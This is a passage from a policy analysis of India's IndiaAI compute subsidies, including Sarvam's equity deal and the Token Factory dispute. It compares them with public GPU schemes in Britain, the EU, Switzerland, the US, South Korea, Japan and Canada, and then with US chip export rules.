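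If the whole bill converts to shares, the state has given away even less, because it has exchanged ₹247 crore of compute for shares worth about the same. Sarvam's main benefits are then the low tender price and an investor that provides GPU time instead of cash. Only the contract would show which version is correct, and it isn't public.

Under the published call, IndiaAI offers grants and compute credits first, and "may" later invest more money in exchange for equity, by mutual agreement. Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model Makers* reported this clause when the call opened. In Sarvam's reported deal, by contrast, the shares are payment for the original compute. A government official told the Economic Times that the state had to capture some value from its support. That may now be a general policy, but it isn't clear whether the other developers have issued debentures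 too.

A stake of 1–2% would give the public a share of any profit Sarvam makes, but the government would have almost no say in the company's decisions unless the contract adds special rights, such as a veto over a sale.

### What developers owe in return

The published call is firmer on some conditions than others. The table compares it with what is known about Sarvam:

| Condition | Published call | Sarvam |
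|---|---|---|
| Milestones | Payment in stages as the developer meets them | Milestones not public |
| Ownership | Developer keeps the intellectual property; government gets a perpetual licence for public use | Any further terms not public |
| Open weights | No requirement | Company promised an open-source release |
| Place of training | No requirement | Chips supplied by Yotta, an Indian provider |
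| Data | Diverse Indian datasets, with no minimum share | Detailed terms not public |
| Other business | No restriction | Any restriction not public |

Milestones are potentially the strongest condition, since the state can stop paying if a developer falls behind. But the public has no way to check them. *Number of Our Users*, on IndiaAI's website, lists the number and type of GPUs, the provider, the subsidy and the duration for each award, but has no column for milestones, licence terms or equity.

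*IndiaAI Mission selects three new start-ups for building India's own foundation model* describes Sarvam's project as an open-source model with 120 billion parameters, to be used in governance and public services. Kotak Neo lists the resulting models at 30 and 105 billion parameters. Outsiders can't tell whether Sarvam met its target, since a model slightly smaller than planned may well be better, and IndiaAI may have approved the change.

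The government's licence lets it use any supported model. Singh said that developers would make money from their models while the government kept "full autonomy to use it for public good", according to Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*. The call doesn't define public use, so it is unclear whether the licence covers a state-owned bank or a private contractor that runs a government service. It also doesn't require the developer to hand over the weights. Even with a licence, a ministry that can only reach a model through the developer's servers depends on that developer staying in business.

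Whether a subsidised model is open depends on what each company promised. Sarvam and Soket described their models as open source, while NeGD's short descriptions of Gnani's and Gan's models don't mention it. A rule in the call requiring open models would have bound every recipient and answered Garrido-Merchán's objection to public machines that produce private models. It would also have put off some companies, because a startup that publishes its weights lets competitors sell access to its model, and a company like Gnani may have few other ways to earn money from a voice model.

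There is no explicit duty to train in India either, but the form of the subsidy probably has much the same effect, since developers spend their compute credits with empanelled providers. A developer could meet the condition that models be "trained on Indian datasets" by fine-tuning a foreign open-weight model on Indian text. That would be hard to square with the call's references to "indigenous" models, but its published criteria don't rule it out.

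The call also leaves recipients free to run other businesses, and that gap became important in November 2026.

### The Token Factory dispute

Sarvam announced a service called Token Factory that month. Businesses send it requests and pay according to how much text the chosen model reads and writes. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) lists seven models in the service's catalogue. One is Sarvam's own 105-billion-parameter model, one is Google's Gemma, and the other five are Chinese (two versions each of DeepSeek and GLM, and one of Kimi). All seven are open-weight, so Sarvam can run copies on GPUs in India without sending customers' data to the companies that made them.

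On 17 November Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned that reliance on foreign models could make India a "digital colony", according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). Two days later Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report on the angry reaction. Critics complained that a company the state had supported to reduce India's dependence on foreign AI was now selling foreign AI.

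According to Amar Ujala's Hindi news report *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026), Sarvam replied that its commercial platform runs on GPUs it bought with private investment. The government likewise said that its aid was for developing indigenous models and that the company's commercial services were separate. webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026) reported that S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said on 25 November that the government had found no misuse of the support.

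The dates support Sarvam. IndiaAI selected the company in April 2025, and Sarvam's reported lease lasted six months. The subsidised cluster could have been serving Chinese models in November 2026 only if the lease had started more than a year late or IndiaAI had extended it. Sarvam had also raised $234 million in the first part of its latest funding round, more than enough to pay for a commercial cluster.

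If the state pays for a company's training, the company can spend more of its private funds on something else. Part of the critics' argument therefore holds even if no subsidised chip ever ran a Chinese model. But almost any grant to a company with more than one product frees up money in this way, and if the state provided most of the compute in exchange for shares, it also has a claim on whatever Token Factory earns.

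IndiaAI could have quickly settled the accusation that Sarvam misused public chips if it had limited subsidised GPU-hours to the approved project and published a record of what ran on them. The portal's FAQ already mentions regular audits. If IndiaAI published a short audit of each large award, people could check how the chips were used without relying on the company or the ministry.

The complaint about purpose, by contrast, would apply even if Sarvam had used every GPU-hour properly. Token Factory would breach the terms only if a clause restricted the company's other business, and the published call has no such clause. Unless Sarvam's private contract contains one, the ministry's finding was correct under the terms the government chose.

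Such a clause would probably do more harm than good. Businesses want to compare models, and a platform that offers only Sarvam's would lose customers to one that also offers other companies' models. Selling access to popular models can pay for research and bring users to the Indian model listed beside them. But a company that earns most of its income from DeepSeek has less reason to spend heavily on replacing it.

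A better test is whether Sarvam produced what the public paid for. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argue in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* that a supported company must answer for the technology it was supposed to develop, but that the policies shaping its commercial choices matter more. Published milestones would allow that accountability. The government could withhold further support if Sarvam missed them, whether or not it sold Chinese models, and would have no reason to object to its other products if it met them.

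### A few developers or many

The dispute was so heated partly because the Mission has committed so much of its money to a few companies. By February 2026, more than 85% of over ₹1,100 crore in compute subsidies had been awarded to developers of Indian generative models, according to Takshashila Institution. Most of this money must have been promised but not yet paid, although the institution describes it as disbursed, because IndiaAI had received only ₹400.94 crore by then. IndiaAI has since put the total subsidies "allocated" at ₹1,325.87 crore.

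BharatGen has the largest award, ₹988.6 crore. *India's Sovereign AI BharatGen Secures Rs 988.6 Crore Under IndiaAI Mission*, a press release in The Tribune, puts that at about two-thirds of a ₹1,500 crore allocation. The award may cover staff and data as well as compute, so it isn't directly comparable with Sarvam's. The 237 portal projects received an average of about 39,000 GPU-hours each, about 1/450 of Sarvam's 17.7 million.

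The first argument for concentrating chips among a few developers is that large training runs finish much sooner on a large cluster. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP takes about 800,000 GPU-hours, or eight days on Sarvam's 4,096 H100s, which leaves time to find mistakes and train again. If IndiaAI had divided those chips equally among 20 developers, each would have had about 205, and the same run would have taken more than five months. Engineers who know how to run thousands of chips together are also scarce, and 20 small teams would each have to learn the same lessons.

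Concentrating GPUs among a few recipients also takes less from other users than it seems to. When most of the Mission's GPUs are idle, Sarvam's use of 4,096 of them doesn't stop a university from renting eight. Recipients do compete for subsidy money and for large connected clusters of the best chips. In July 2026, Business Standard asked whether IndiaAI should treat every applicant equally when high-end compute is scarce.

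Those who want to spread the support point out that nobody knows in advance which developer will succeed. Making two large awards is therefore risky, and the panel that chooses the winners keeps its scoring private. Early winners also tend to gain further advantages. PIB reports that Sarvam is working with the agency that runs India's national identity system, with Odisha on a 50-megawatt AI data centre, and with Tamil Nadu on a 20-megawatt one. Another startup with equally good engineers would struggle to catch up.

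Many useful projects don't need a big cluster. When IndiaAI announced its second group of developers, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the government would prefer small models for fields such as education, health care and farming, though it would still need large ones, according to Business Standard. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan would judge India's policy by the depth of the industry it creates, including the companies that run models and build applications, rather than by how many developers the government selects or how much compute it gives them.

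The weakness of this position is low demand. At the full portal price of ₹153 an hour, Sarvam's ₹246.71 crore would buy about 3,200 projects 5,000 H100-hours each, but the portal has attracted only a few hundred users. Money taken from Sarvam or BharatGen would mostly go unspent unless the government first changed the rules, for instance by lowering the revenue threshold for startups, reviewing large requests every week, and paying the full cost of small ones.

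IndiaAI could also choose developers in stages. It could give 20 developers 250,000 GPU-hours each, about what Engineering Group used, to train a small model. That would use 5 million of the 17.7 million hours in Sarvam's award. The remaining 12.7 million would keep all 4,096 chips busy for another 129 days, long enough for one or two serious training runs by the teams that had done best. The call's milestone payments already allow staged support. This approach would delay the first large model by several months, and the losing teams would complain, but IndiaAI would be choosing on results rather than proposals.

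## How other governments provide chips to their developers

India rents nearly all its GPUs from private companies and asks most users to pay part of the price. Britain, Switzerland and the EU instead own or part-own supercomputers and give away time on them. South Korea lends GPUs to a few companies and drops the weaker companies as the programme proceeds, while Japan and Canada pay part of a developer's cloud bill. The US government mostly helps academics, since the leading American companies buy their own chips.

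### Britain's free supercomputer time

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the UK's group of public supercomputers for AI. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200s, according to the government's guidance page *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Each GH200 combines an H100-class GPU with a general-purpose processor. Cambridge's Dawn has 1,024 Intel GPUs. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder that runs most of the application routes, offers time on a third machine, Zenith, through *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*.

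Isambard-AI has about a seventh as many GPUs as India's scheme, but they are all in one machine, so it can support a larger training run than Sarvam's 4,096 chips allowed. Running continuously, it would supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year.

Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes three awards of computing time. The Gateway route gives researchers in universities, companies and other organisations up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, and suits first-time users or people testing code before applying for more time. Rapid Access gives small and medium-sized companies up to 20,000 GPU-hours, also over three months. AI Open Access gives between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours over six or twelve months for work in fields such as medicine, nuclear fusion and materials science. The awards include no cash, so projects have to pay their own staff.

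Companies can use this time to develop products they intend to sell. But UKRI says Rapid Access supports products only before they reach the market, so a startup can't use the free chips to serve paying customers. All AIRR projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it.

The latest Open Access round closed on 17 July 2026, and the earliest projects could start on 24 August. The government's guidance, *AI open access call* (2026), sets the round's budget at up to 8 million GPU-hours, enough for five projects at the maximum size or 160 at the minimum.

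Although the chips are free, subsidy rules require companies to fund part of each project themselves. For experimental development, the value of the compute can be at most 45% of total eligible project costs for a small company, or 35% for a medium-sized one. For feasibility studies and industrial research, the limits are 70% for a small company and 60% for a medium-sized one. A small company that receives GPU-hours worth £1 million for experimental development therefore needs a project costing at least £2.22 million, and has to fund the other £1.22 million. For industrial research, it has to fund only about £430,000. Academic organisations are exempt.

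A company needs less cash under the British scheme than under India's 40% discount, even where the percentages look similar. A British company pays nothing for computing but has to show that it is spending on the rest of the project. Software development counts towards that, so a startup that already employs engineers may meet much of the requirement without finding new money.

### Reviewers who are also applicants

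UKRI chooses Open Access projects through an unusual process in which each applicant reviews up to five other proposals. It rejects the proposal of anyone who misses the review deadline, and it divides reviewers into separate pools so that nobody can improve their own ranking by marking down a rival.

Proposals fall into three tiers by score. UKRI gives hours to the top tier first, using a partial lottery if there aren't enough hours for all of it, and then draws from the middle tier until the budget runs out. Only proposals above a quality threshold can enter the lottery. UKRI and the business department make the final decision.

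Reviewers of proposals to use a supercomputer can usually separate strong proposals from weak ones much more reliably than they can rank the strong ones. Holding a lottery among proposals of similar quality therefore lowers the quality of the winning proposals only slightly, and it stops famous laboratories from winning every close decision. However, applicants have to show their plans to other applicants, so a startup with a new training method may leave out the details that would have persuaded the reviewers.

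The criteria also include a direct test of additionality, which India's published criteria for foundation models lack. Reviewers consider whether the project offers an opportunity that would not be possible without AIRR, and applicants must show that their progress depends on getting more compute. A well-funded company could still claim this, but it would have to make its case to people who use GPUs themselves.

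UKRI and the business department can also pause a project to make room for urgent national work. They promise to give as much notice as possible and to help with rescheduling. A pause mainly causes delay, which can be serious for a startup that has promised a customer a delivery date.

### The Sovereign AI Unit and its startups

The most promising British startups can apply separately to the government's Sovereign AI Unit, which has up to £500 million in funding. The unit invests in AI companies and also awards them time on AIRR, with up to 1 million GPU-hours available per startup, according to its *Procurement* page. Applicants must do substantial AI research and development in the UK, and the unit judges them on strategic relevance, growth plans, technical quality and how much compute they need. Successful companies go through due diligence and must comply with UK law, including copyright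 law.

The unit can combine compute with other help for startups. It invests in some companies directly, offers government contracts worth up to £100 million in total, and refunds visa costs for foreign recruits.

In Britain, six startups in the first group received supercomputer time. The government's unit obtained a right of first refusal on future investments in some of the recipients, which lets it invest in a later round before its place goes to someone else. The British government has to pay for any shares it takes, but it can wait to see whether the company does well. Under the reported deal with Sarvam, the Indian government receives shares in return for the compute it provides.

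In the three months after launch, the unit received more than 200 applications for a total of over 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is about 1.4 times what Isambard-AI could supply in a year if it did nothing else. In June 2026 the government responded by doubling the compute for these startups. Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* valued the original offer at around £20 million a year. If a GPU-hour is worth £2, the original offer would be 10 million hours, and double that would meet less than a third of the requests.

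Requests for free chip time are a poor measure of need, because applicants lose nothing by asking for more. Still, the average request was about 335,000 hours, a third of the maximum, so most startups can't have asked for the full amount. India's portal had sanctioned only 9.3 million hours by July 2026, although it had far more chips available. The two countries differ in many ways, but the obvious explanation for the gap is that British startups don't have to pay.

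### The models being trained on Isambard-AI

Lumen Sovereign is the most ambitious model among the supported startups. The British company Cosine is developing it for banks, defence companies and other regulated users. Cosine's *The Sovereign Frontier Model* says the Sovereign AI programme provided the compute and that training takes place on Isambard-AI. FinTech Global's *Cosine builds UK’s first sovereign frontier AI model* (2026) reports that Cosine will train the model from scratch on its own datasets and wants it ready by the end of 2026.

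Cosine has assembled a coalition of large companies, including BT, HSBC and BAE, to help define what the model should do. They have signed memoranda rather than contracts, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE*, so none of them is yet obliged to buy the model.

If Cosine received the maximum of 1 million GPU-hours and achieved 35% utilisation, it could perform about 1.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. That would be enough to train a model with 20 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, but would leave nothing for experiments. Pre-training Beam took more than two and a half times as much compute. The word "frontier" in Cosine's description therefore looks optimistic unless the company has a lot of other compute.

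Cosine also says that customers will control where the model runs. To do so they would need the weights, which Cosine could supply under contract without publishing them. The Open Access guidance doesn't require companies to release their models either. Companies can therefore use Britain's public compute to train private models, as they can with India's.

A smaller project, UK-LLM, has released open models for the languages of the British Isles. Niven reports in *UK unveils Sovereign AI collaboration designed for its languages and public services* that one of them, Caernarfon 3B, is the first language model trained solely on British compute. It works in English, Irish, Welsh and Scottish Gaelic. A model with 3 billion parameters needs only a small fraction of Isambard-AI's capacity, so it is a much safer, though less exciting, use of publicly funded computing time than trying to train a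 frontier model.

### Waiting for the next machine

A government that owns its computers has to plan years ahead. The UK has committed £1 billion to expanding public compute twenty-fold in five years (*AIRR compute opportunity AI for Science*). Its next large computer, a £750 million system with several kinds of chip, should start running in 2030 (University of Bristol, *UK Sovereign AI*), too late for a startup that needs GPUs in 2027.

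Renting chips would fill the gap faster, and the government may be moving towards that. In July 2026 it added a "cloud access call" to the documents on its *AI Research Resource* (2026) page. India began with rented chips and is now ordering a computer of its own. Both governments seem to have found that they need more than one source of chips.

### The EU's shared machines

EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating countries, part-owns supercomputers across Europe. By October 2025 it had chosen 19 AI Factories, which are supercomputing centres that also give AI developers training and technical help. Startups and small companies can use them free for research and innovation. Beginners get a small trial allocation, experienced users can get up to 50,000 GPU-hours through a fast route, and larger projects go through a fuller review for up to a year of access. A company can use the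 free access to develop a commercial product, but it has to pay for ordinary commercial computing, which is a separate service.

The EU made one of its largest known awards to individual companies through a competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge. In 2024, four companies each won 2 million GPU-hours and €250,000. In return, they had to publish either their research findings or a model with an open licence for at least non-commercial use. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, used its hours on the Finnish supercomputer LUMI to train a 30-billion-parameter open-weight model for European languages.

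By peak speed, Tilde's 2 million GPU-hours on LUMI were equivalent to about 775,000 H100-hours, less than the cap for a British startup. LUMI uses AMD's MI250X, which has a peak of about 383 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, 39% of an H100's. Publicly owned machines often stay in service for five years or more, so a GPU-hour on an older one can provide much less computing than an hour on a new one.

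The EU's planned gigafactories would be far larger. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a plan for four or five, each with about 100,000 processors and run by a European-led consortium. By November 2026 the plan had grown to seven, for about €30 billion in total (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, 2026). That is about €4.3 billion each, consistent with Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate of three to five billion dollars for a 100,000-processor cluster.

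A gigafactory is so expensive that full public ownership is difficult, so the EU pays part of the cost and brings in private investors, who will want paying customers. It will probably work more like a commercial cloud with some hours reserved for public purposes than like Isambard-AI. Power is also a problem. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a 100,000-GPU cluster needs 130 to 180 megawatts, and industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much in Europe as in the United States.

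### Switzerland's Apertus

Switzerland has the simplest arrangement. Its national supercomputing centre in Lugano runs Alps, which has 10,752 GH200s, almost twice as many as Isambard-AI. Researchers at Swiss institutions lead the AI projects that run on it. The country's two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, worked with the centre to train Apertus, a family of open models released in September 2025.

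The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. Using the formula for training compute:

$$6 \times 70 \times 10^{9} \times 15 \times 10^{12} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

The run used up to 4,096 GPUs and took about 6 million GPU-hours, which implies utilisation of roughly 30%. Those GPU-hours were about 6% of what Alps can supply in a year. Under British rules, the same project would have needed more than four times the largest Open Access award.

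Public money already funded the machine and the researchers behind Apertus, so no company had to win a contest, issue shares or find matching funds. The team published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the data. The licence allows commercial use, so a Swiss bank can adapt the model and sell a service based on it. This largely answers Garrido-Merchán's complaint that public machines produce private models.

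Many people who could legally use an open model can't afford to. Just loading the larger Apertus model takes 140 gigabytes, nearly all the memory of two H100s. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University study by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), recommends a public compute strategy that covers fine-tuning and inference as well as development. A scheme that pays only for training may leave a ministry or a small company without the compute to run a free model.

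Switzerland's method also depends on unusually strong public institutions. The two institutes already employed the researchers, and the centre had decades of experience with large computers. A government that bought 10,000 GPUs without people with similar expertise would have no reason to expect to produce a model like Apertus.

### The American research resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) serves people who have largely been left out of the American AI boom. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, started a pilot in January 2024. The pilot combines time on federal supercomputers with cloud credits and other help from companies. Nvidia initially pledged $30 million in support and Microsoft $20 million.

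Researchers and teachers at American institutions can apply to NAIRR. Startups with a federal research grant can too, but the awards are for research and education, so a company can't use them as cheap cloud computing for its customers. NAIRR lets university groups study large models or train small ones, and was never meant to produce a rival to OpenAI or Anthropic.

Donated compute costs taxpayers little but makes the programme dependent on its donors. A chipmaker that donates gains a generation of researchers who know its software, but it can stop donating when supply is tight. A programme with a state-owned machine is less vulnerable to losing access in this way, although it still needs funding to replace the machine.

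The largest American award for an open model came separately. In August 2025 NSF committed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit, to build fully open models for science. The project is closer to what other countries mean by a national model, though the institute must share its data and methods as well as its weights. The award funds one experienced team for several years, whereas a British startup gets at most 1 million hours.

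### South Korea's contest

South Korea set up an elimination contest to select a national model. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams from 15 applicants: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the startup Upstage. It planned to spend about ₩530 billion ($390 million) on GPUs, data and staff, and to review the teams roughly every six months until two remained. The target was for their models to reach at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models.

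The government planned to lend each team that needed chips about 500 GPUs at first and 1,000 or more if it stayed in the competition. SK Telecom and Naver already had large clusters, so they rented GPUs to their competitors in the first stage instead of receiving any. This was a sensible use of chips already in the country.

At the first review, in January 2026, benchmark tests counted for 40 points out of 100, expert judges for 35 and users for 25. NC AI scored too low to continue. Naver scored high enough, but the ministry disqualified it because its model used the trained weights of a vision encoder, which turns images into numbers a language model can process, from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry wanted teams to train their own weights from scratch.

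Critics complained that the ministry had not made the rule clear enough in advance. Two other teams defended themselves against similar accusations, and Upstage held a public session to show that it had trained its model itself. Korean researchers argued for several weeks about how much foreign technology a national model could contain, a question that India's call leaves open.

The argument for a strict rule is that engineers learn most from doing the whole job. A team that has trained every part of a model knows how to fix it and how to build the next one. The rule does less for security of supply, because Alibaba can't take back an encoder that Naver has already downloaded. A team that trains its own encoder must also use scarce GPU-hours on something it could have had for free. If the aim is a useful model at the lowest cost, Naver's shortcut was reasonable.

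The ministry reopened a place because losing two teams at once had left the contest smaller than planned. Naver and NC AI declined to try again. The startup Motif Technologies won the place in February 2026, with 768 Nvidia B200s to train on. At peak speed, these match about 1,750 H100s. Over six months they would provide about 7.5 million H100-hours, more than Apertus needed but less than half of Sarvam's award.

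Eliminated teams lose the government's GPUs but keep what they have built. All five original teams had released model weights by the first review, so other developers could use even the eliminated teams' work. This is a considerable advantage over funding a single private model that fails, although five teams training similar Korean models also repeat much of each other's work.

A large training run can take more than half of the six months between reviews, which leaves teams little time to experiment or recover from a mistake. Because benchmarks carry the most points, teams also have a reason to train for the tests and neglect less visible work. A longer cycle would reduce both problems, but it would keep more GPUs with teams that are going to lose.

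South Korea has also bought its own chips. It set aside about ₩1.46 trillion in 2025 for some 13,000 GPUs, which private cloud companies house and operate. As in Britain, the state carries the risk that the chips will be idle or out of date, but it doesn't have to build or run a data centre.

### Paying part of the bill in Japan and Canada

Japan's economy ministry started its GENIAC programme (Generative AI Accelerator Challenge) in February 2024. It selects developers in rounds and pays part of their computing costs on commercial clouds, commonly half for a large company and two-thirds for a small one. The first round supported 10 organisations for about six months and cost around ¥8.4 billion. The second round supported 20 organisations and the third 24.

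GENIAC divides its chips among many developers. In the second round, Amazon set up 127 machines with eight H100s each for 12 developers, an average of about 85 GPUs per developer. At 35% utilisation, 85 H100s running for six months can perform about 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. That is enough to train a moderately sized specialised model or do a lot of fine-tuning, and many participants have spent their money on such work.

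Participants report their progress and share what they have learned with one another. Many have published their models, but companies may keep theirs private. South Korea drops the weakest developers in the middle of a round, whereas this programme lets them finish their projects and then makes them compete against newcomers for the next one. This puts less pressure on developers, which suits a programme designed more to give many companies experience than to produce a champion.

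GENIAC is a small part of Japan's AI spending. Japan and the United Arab Emirates account for more than two-thirds of the national AI investment that governments have disclosed, according to a Center for a New American Security index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Most of that money goes to infrastructure projects much larger than a six-month cloud grant.

Canada's AI Compute Access Fund has C$300 million for small and medium-sized companies. A project at the C$5 million ceiling gets about C$3.3 million if its compute is in Canada, so the fund could support around 90 projects of that size. The fund pays companies only after they have bought the compute.

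Canada's fund differs most clearly from the other schemes in its explicit rule on location. Once it stops paying for foreign compute in April 2027, companies will have to find a supplier with a data centre in Canada, and may pay more as a result. They will still have more choice than Indian developers, who can spend their subsidies only with approved providers.

Canada's best-known model developer is Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses. In December 2024 the government promised it up to C$240 million towards computing capacity in a new Canadian data centre, an amount equal to 80% of the fund for all small companies. Like India, Canada has an open scheme with published rules for ordinary applicants and a much larger deal, negotiated case by case, for a company it hopes will compete abroad.

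### How India's choices differ

India charges for chip time that several other governments give away, partly because of who owns the chips. Britain has bought Isambard-AI, so leaving it idle saves little except electricity, and it makes sense to give time on it to anyone with a good project. The Indian state currently pays only for the hours people use, so charging for them saves public money. If India goes ahead with its plan to buy five years of GPU time in advance, the charge will mostly deter people from using what the state has already paid for.

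Governments that give away compute need a fair way to turn applicants down. Britain uses reviewers and a lottery, and South Korea uses public tests. India's portal hasn't needed much rationing because its price limits demand, but if it offered free hours, applications would soon fill the committee's monthly list. IndiaAI would be wise to choose a selection method before that happens.

India's top award, Sarvam's 17.7 million H100-hours, is about three times what the Swiss used for Apertus and nearly 18 times the British limit for a startup. India therefore does not trail these countries in supplying chips to its chosen companies, but it has been less successful at getting chips to everyone else and at saying publicly what the chosen companies must deliver.

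South Korea's teams published their models, all faced the same review and lost their GPUs if they failed it. India's milestone payments could work in much the same way if IndiaAI published the milestones, and it wouldn't have to copy South Korea's six-month deadlines.

Switzerland and the EU's 2024 competition have the strictest openness requirements, while Britain and India largely let developers decide how open to be. Strict requirements are easier to apply to a university than to a startup that hopes to sell access to its model. As a compromise, a government could let a company keep its newest model private for a year or two before requiring it to publish the weights. The public would then be able to keep a model it had paid for, although it would be an older one.

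The table gives the main terms of each country's scheme. The figures are only a guide to scale, because a GPU-hour provides more computing on some chips than on others, and each "largest allocation" is either the largest known or the largest permitted.

| Country | Form of subsidy | Chips or money | Largest single allocation | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Discounted cloud time; larger awards for foundation models | About 38,000 GPUs offered | ₹988.6 crore (BharatGen); 17.7 million H100-hours (Sarvam) | Milestones and a government licence to use the model |
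| UK | Free time on state-owned machines | 5,448 GH200s in Isambard-AI, plus smaller machines | Up to 1.4 million GPU-hours for research; 1 million for a startup | Work takes place in the UK and aims to benefit it |
| EU | Free time on jointly owned machines | 19 AI Factories | 2 million GPU-hours each for four companies in 2024 | Winners publish a model or their findings |
| Switzerland | Free time on a state-owned machine | 10,752 GH200s in Alps | About 6 million GPU-hours (Apertus) | Researchers at Swiss institutions lead the work |
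| US | Public machines and donated cloud time | Federal computers plus company contributions | $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia (Allen Institute, separate from NAIRR) | Research and education; fully open models for the Allen Institute |
| South Korea | GPUs lent to contestants | About ₩530 billion | 768 B200s (Motif) | Teams train their own weights and pass regular reviews |
| Japan | Part of the cloud bill | About ¥8.4 billion in the first round | Average of about 85 H100s among Amazon's users in round two | Developers report progress and share lessons |
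| Canada | Two-thirds of the bill for domestic compute | C$300 million fund | About C$3.3 million from the fund; up to C$240 million for Cohere separately | Compute must be in Canada from April 2027 |

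## How export rules and ownership decide where the chips go

A subsidy can lower the price of a GPU-hour, but a company or government still has to buy the GPU. American companies design nearly all the chips in the schemes described so far and rely on Taiwanese factories to make them. The US government decides which countries may receive the chips, and cloud companies with far larger budgets compete for the same supply.

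### A short list of suppliers

Five companies account for most of the world's AI compute, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are American, and Huawei is Chinese. Google and Amazon mostly rent out their chips through their own clouds, so an Indian or Korean company that wants to own hardware usually buys from Nvidia or AMD.

These designers outsource fabrication, mostly to TSMC in Taiwan. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, almost all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A packaging plant then joins the memory to the processor. A shortage at any of these steps limits the number of finished chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes the whole chain as increasingly strained, and Woodward and Rogoyski report shortages of GPUs and memory.

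Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. A government refused American chips therefore can't expect Huawei to supply replacements in large numbers.

By 2026 chip production had become a binding constraint on new AI data centres, according to research summarised in *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The largest customers protect themselves by ordering far ahead. In October 2025 Nvidia said it expected about $500 billion in sales of its two newest generations of chips by the end of 2026, largely from orders it already had.

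Indian providers are badly placed to compete with those buyers. A data-centre GPU costs about $30,000, or ₹28 lakh, according to a guest on ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast discussion *EMERGENCY EDITION*. An H100 rented around the clock at the portal price of ₹153 an hour earns ₹13.4 lakh a year, so covering the chip's cost takes more than two years, before electricity, buildings or staff. If customers use it only 22% of the time, it takes more than nine years. A provider that has to match the lowest bid can't pass on the extra cost of early delivery.

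### The January 2025 framework

The US began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it began requiring licences for sales to several dozen other countries, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, mainly because it feared that chips sent there would end up in China. Companies in most other countries, including India, could still buy chips without a licence.

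In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have put every country into one of three groups:

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The US and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea | Unrestricted |
| Second | Most of the world, including India, Switzerland, the UAE and Saudi Arabia | Small orders allowed; larger ones need a licence and count towards a national cap |
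| Third | China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes | Almost none |

In the second group, a buyer could import up to about 1,700 H100s, or the same computing power in other chips, after a simple notification. Larger orders needed a licence, and each country had a cap of roughly 50,000 H100s. To exceed that cap, a company had to become a "verified end user", which required it to protect its data centres against intruders and hackers, account for its chips twice a year and accept inspections by US officials.

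A company from the first group could build in any second-group country with one authorisation, while a company from the second group needed a separate authorisation for each country. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told ChinaTalk that this could mean fewer licences overall, because Microsoft had previously needed one for every shipment to the UAE. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, expected many small national cloud projects to fail the approval process, though he wondered whether some of them should be building AI data centres.

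The framework would have made it easier for a country like India to rent chips from Microsoft than to own them. Sarvam's 4,096 H100s were more than twice the 1,700 limit, so their supplier would have needed a licence. The 14,376 H100s and H200s in India's first tender would have used at least 29% of the national cap. IndiaAI opened the price bids for that tender on 22 January 2025, a week after the US published the framework, so the bidders had to quote prices without knowing whether they could import the chips.

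The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which chip companies and several allied governments had objected to. But the administration didn't formally repeal the rule for another 18 months, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says companies were unsure in the meantime which parts still applied.

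### The rules in late 2026

The replacement, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. This rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, has no worldwide tiers or national caps. It keeps the licence requirement for countries that had one before 2025 and extends it to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China.

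Companies with headquarters in the US are exempt from the new licence requirement in those five countries if the exporter reports the sale. A Malaysian company that builds a cluster for its government needs a licence, while Microsoft can import the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia without one. The easiest way for these countries to get more chips is still to let an American company own them, as it was under the abandoned framework.

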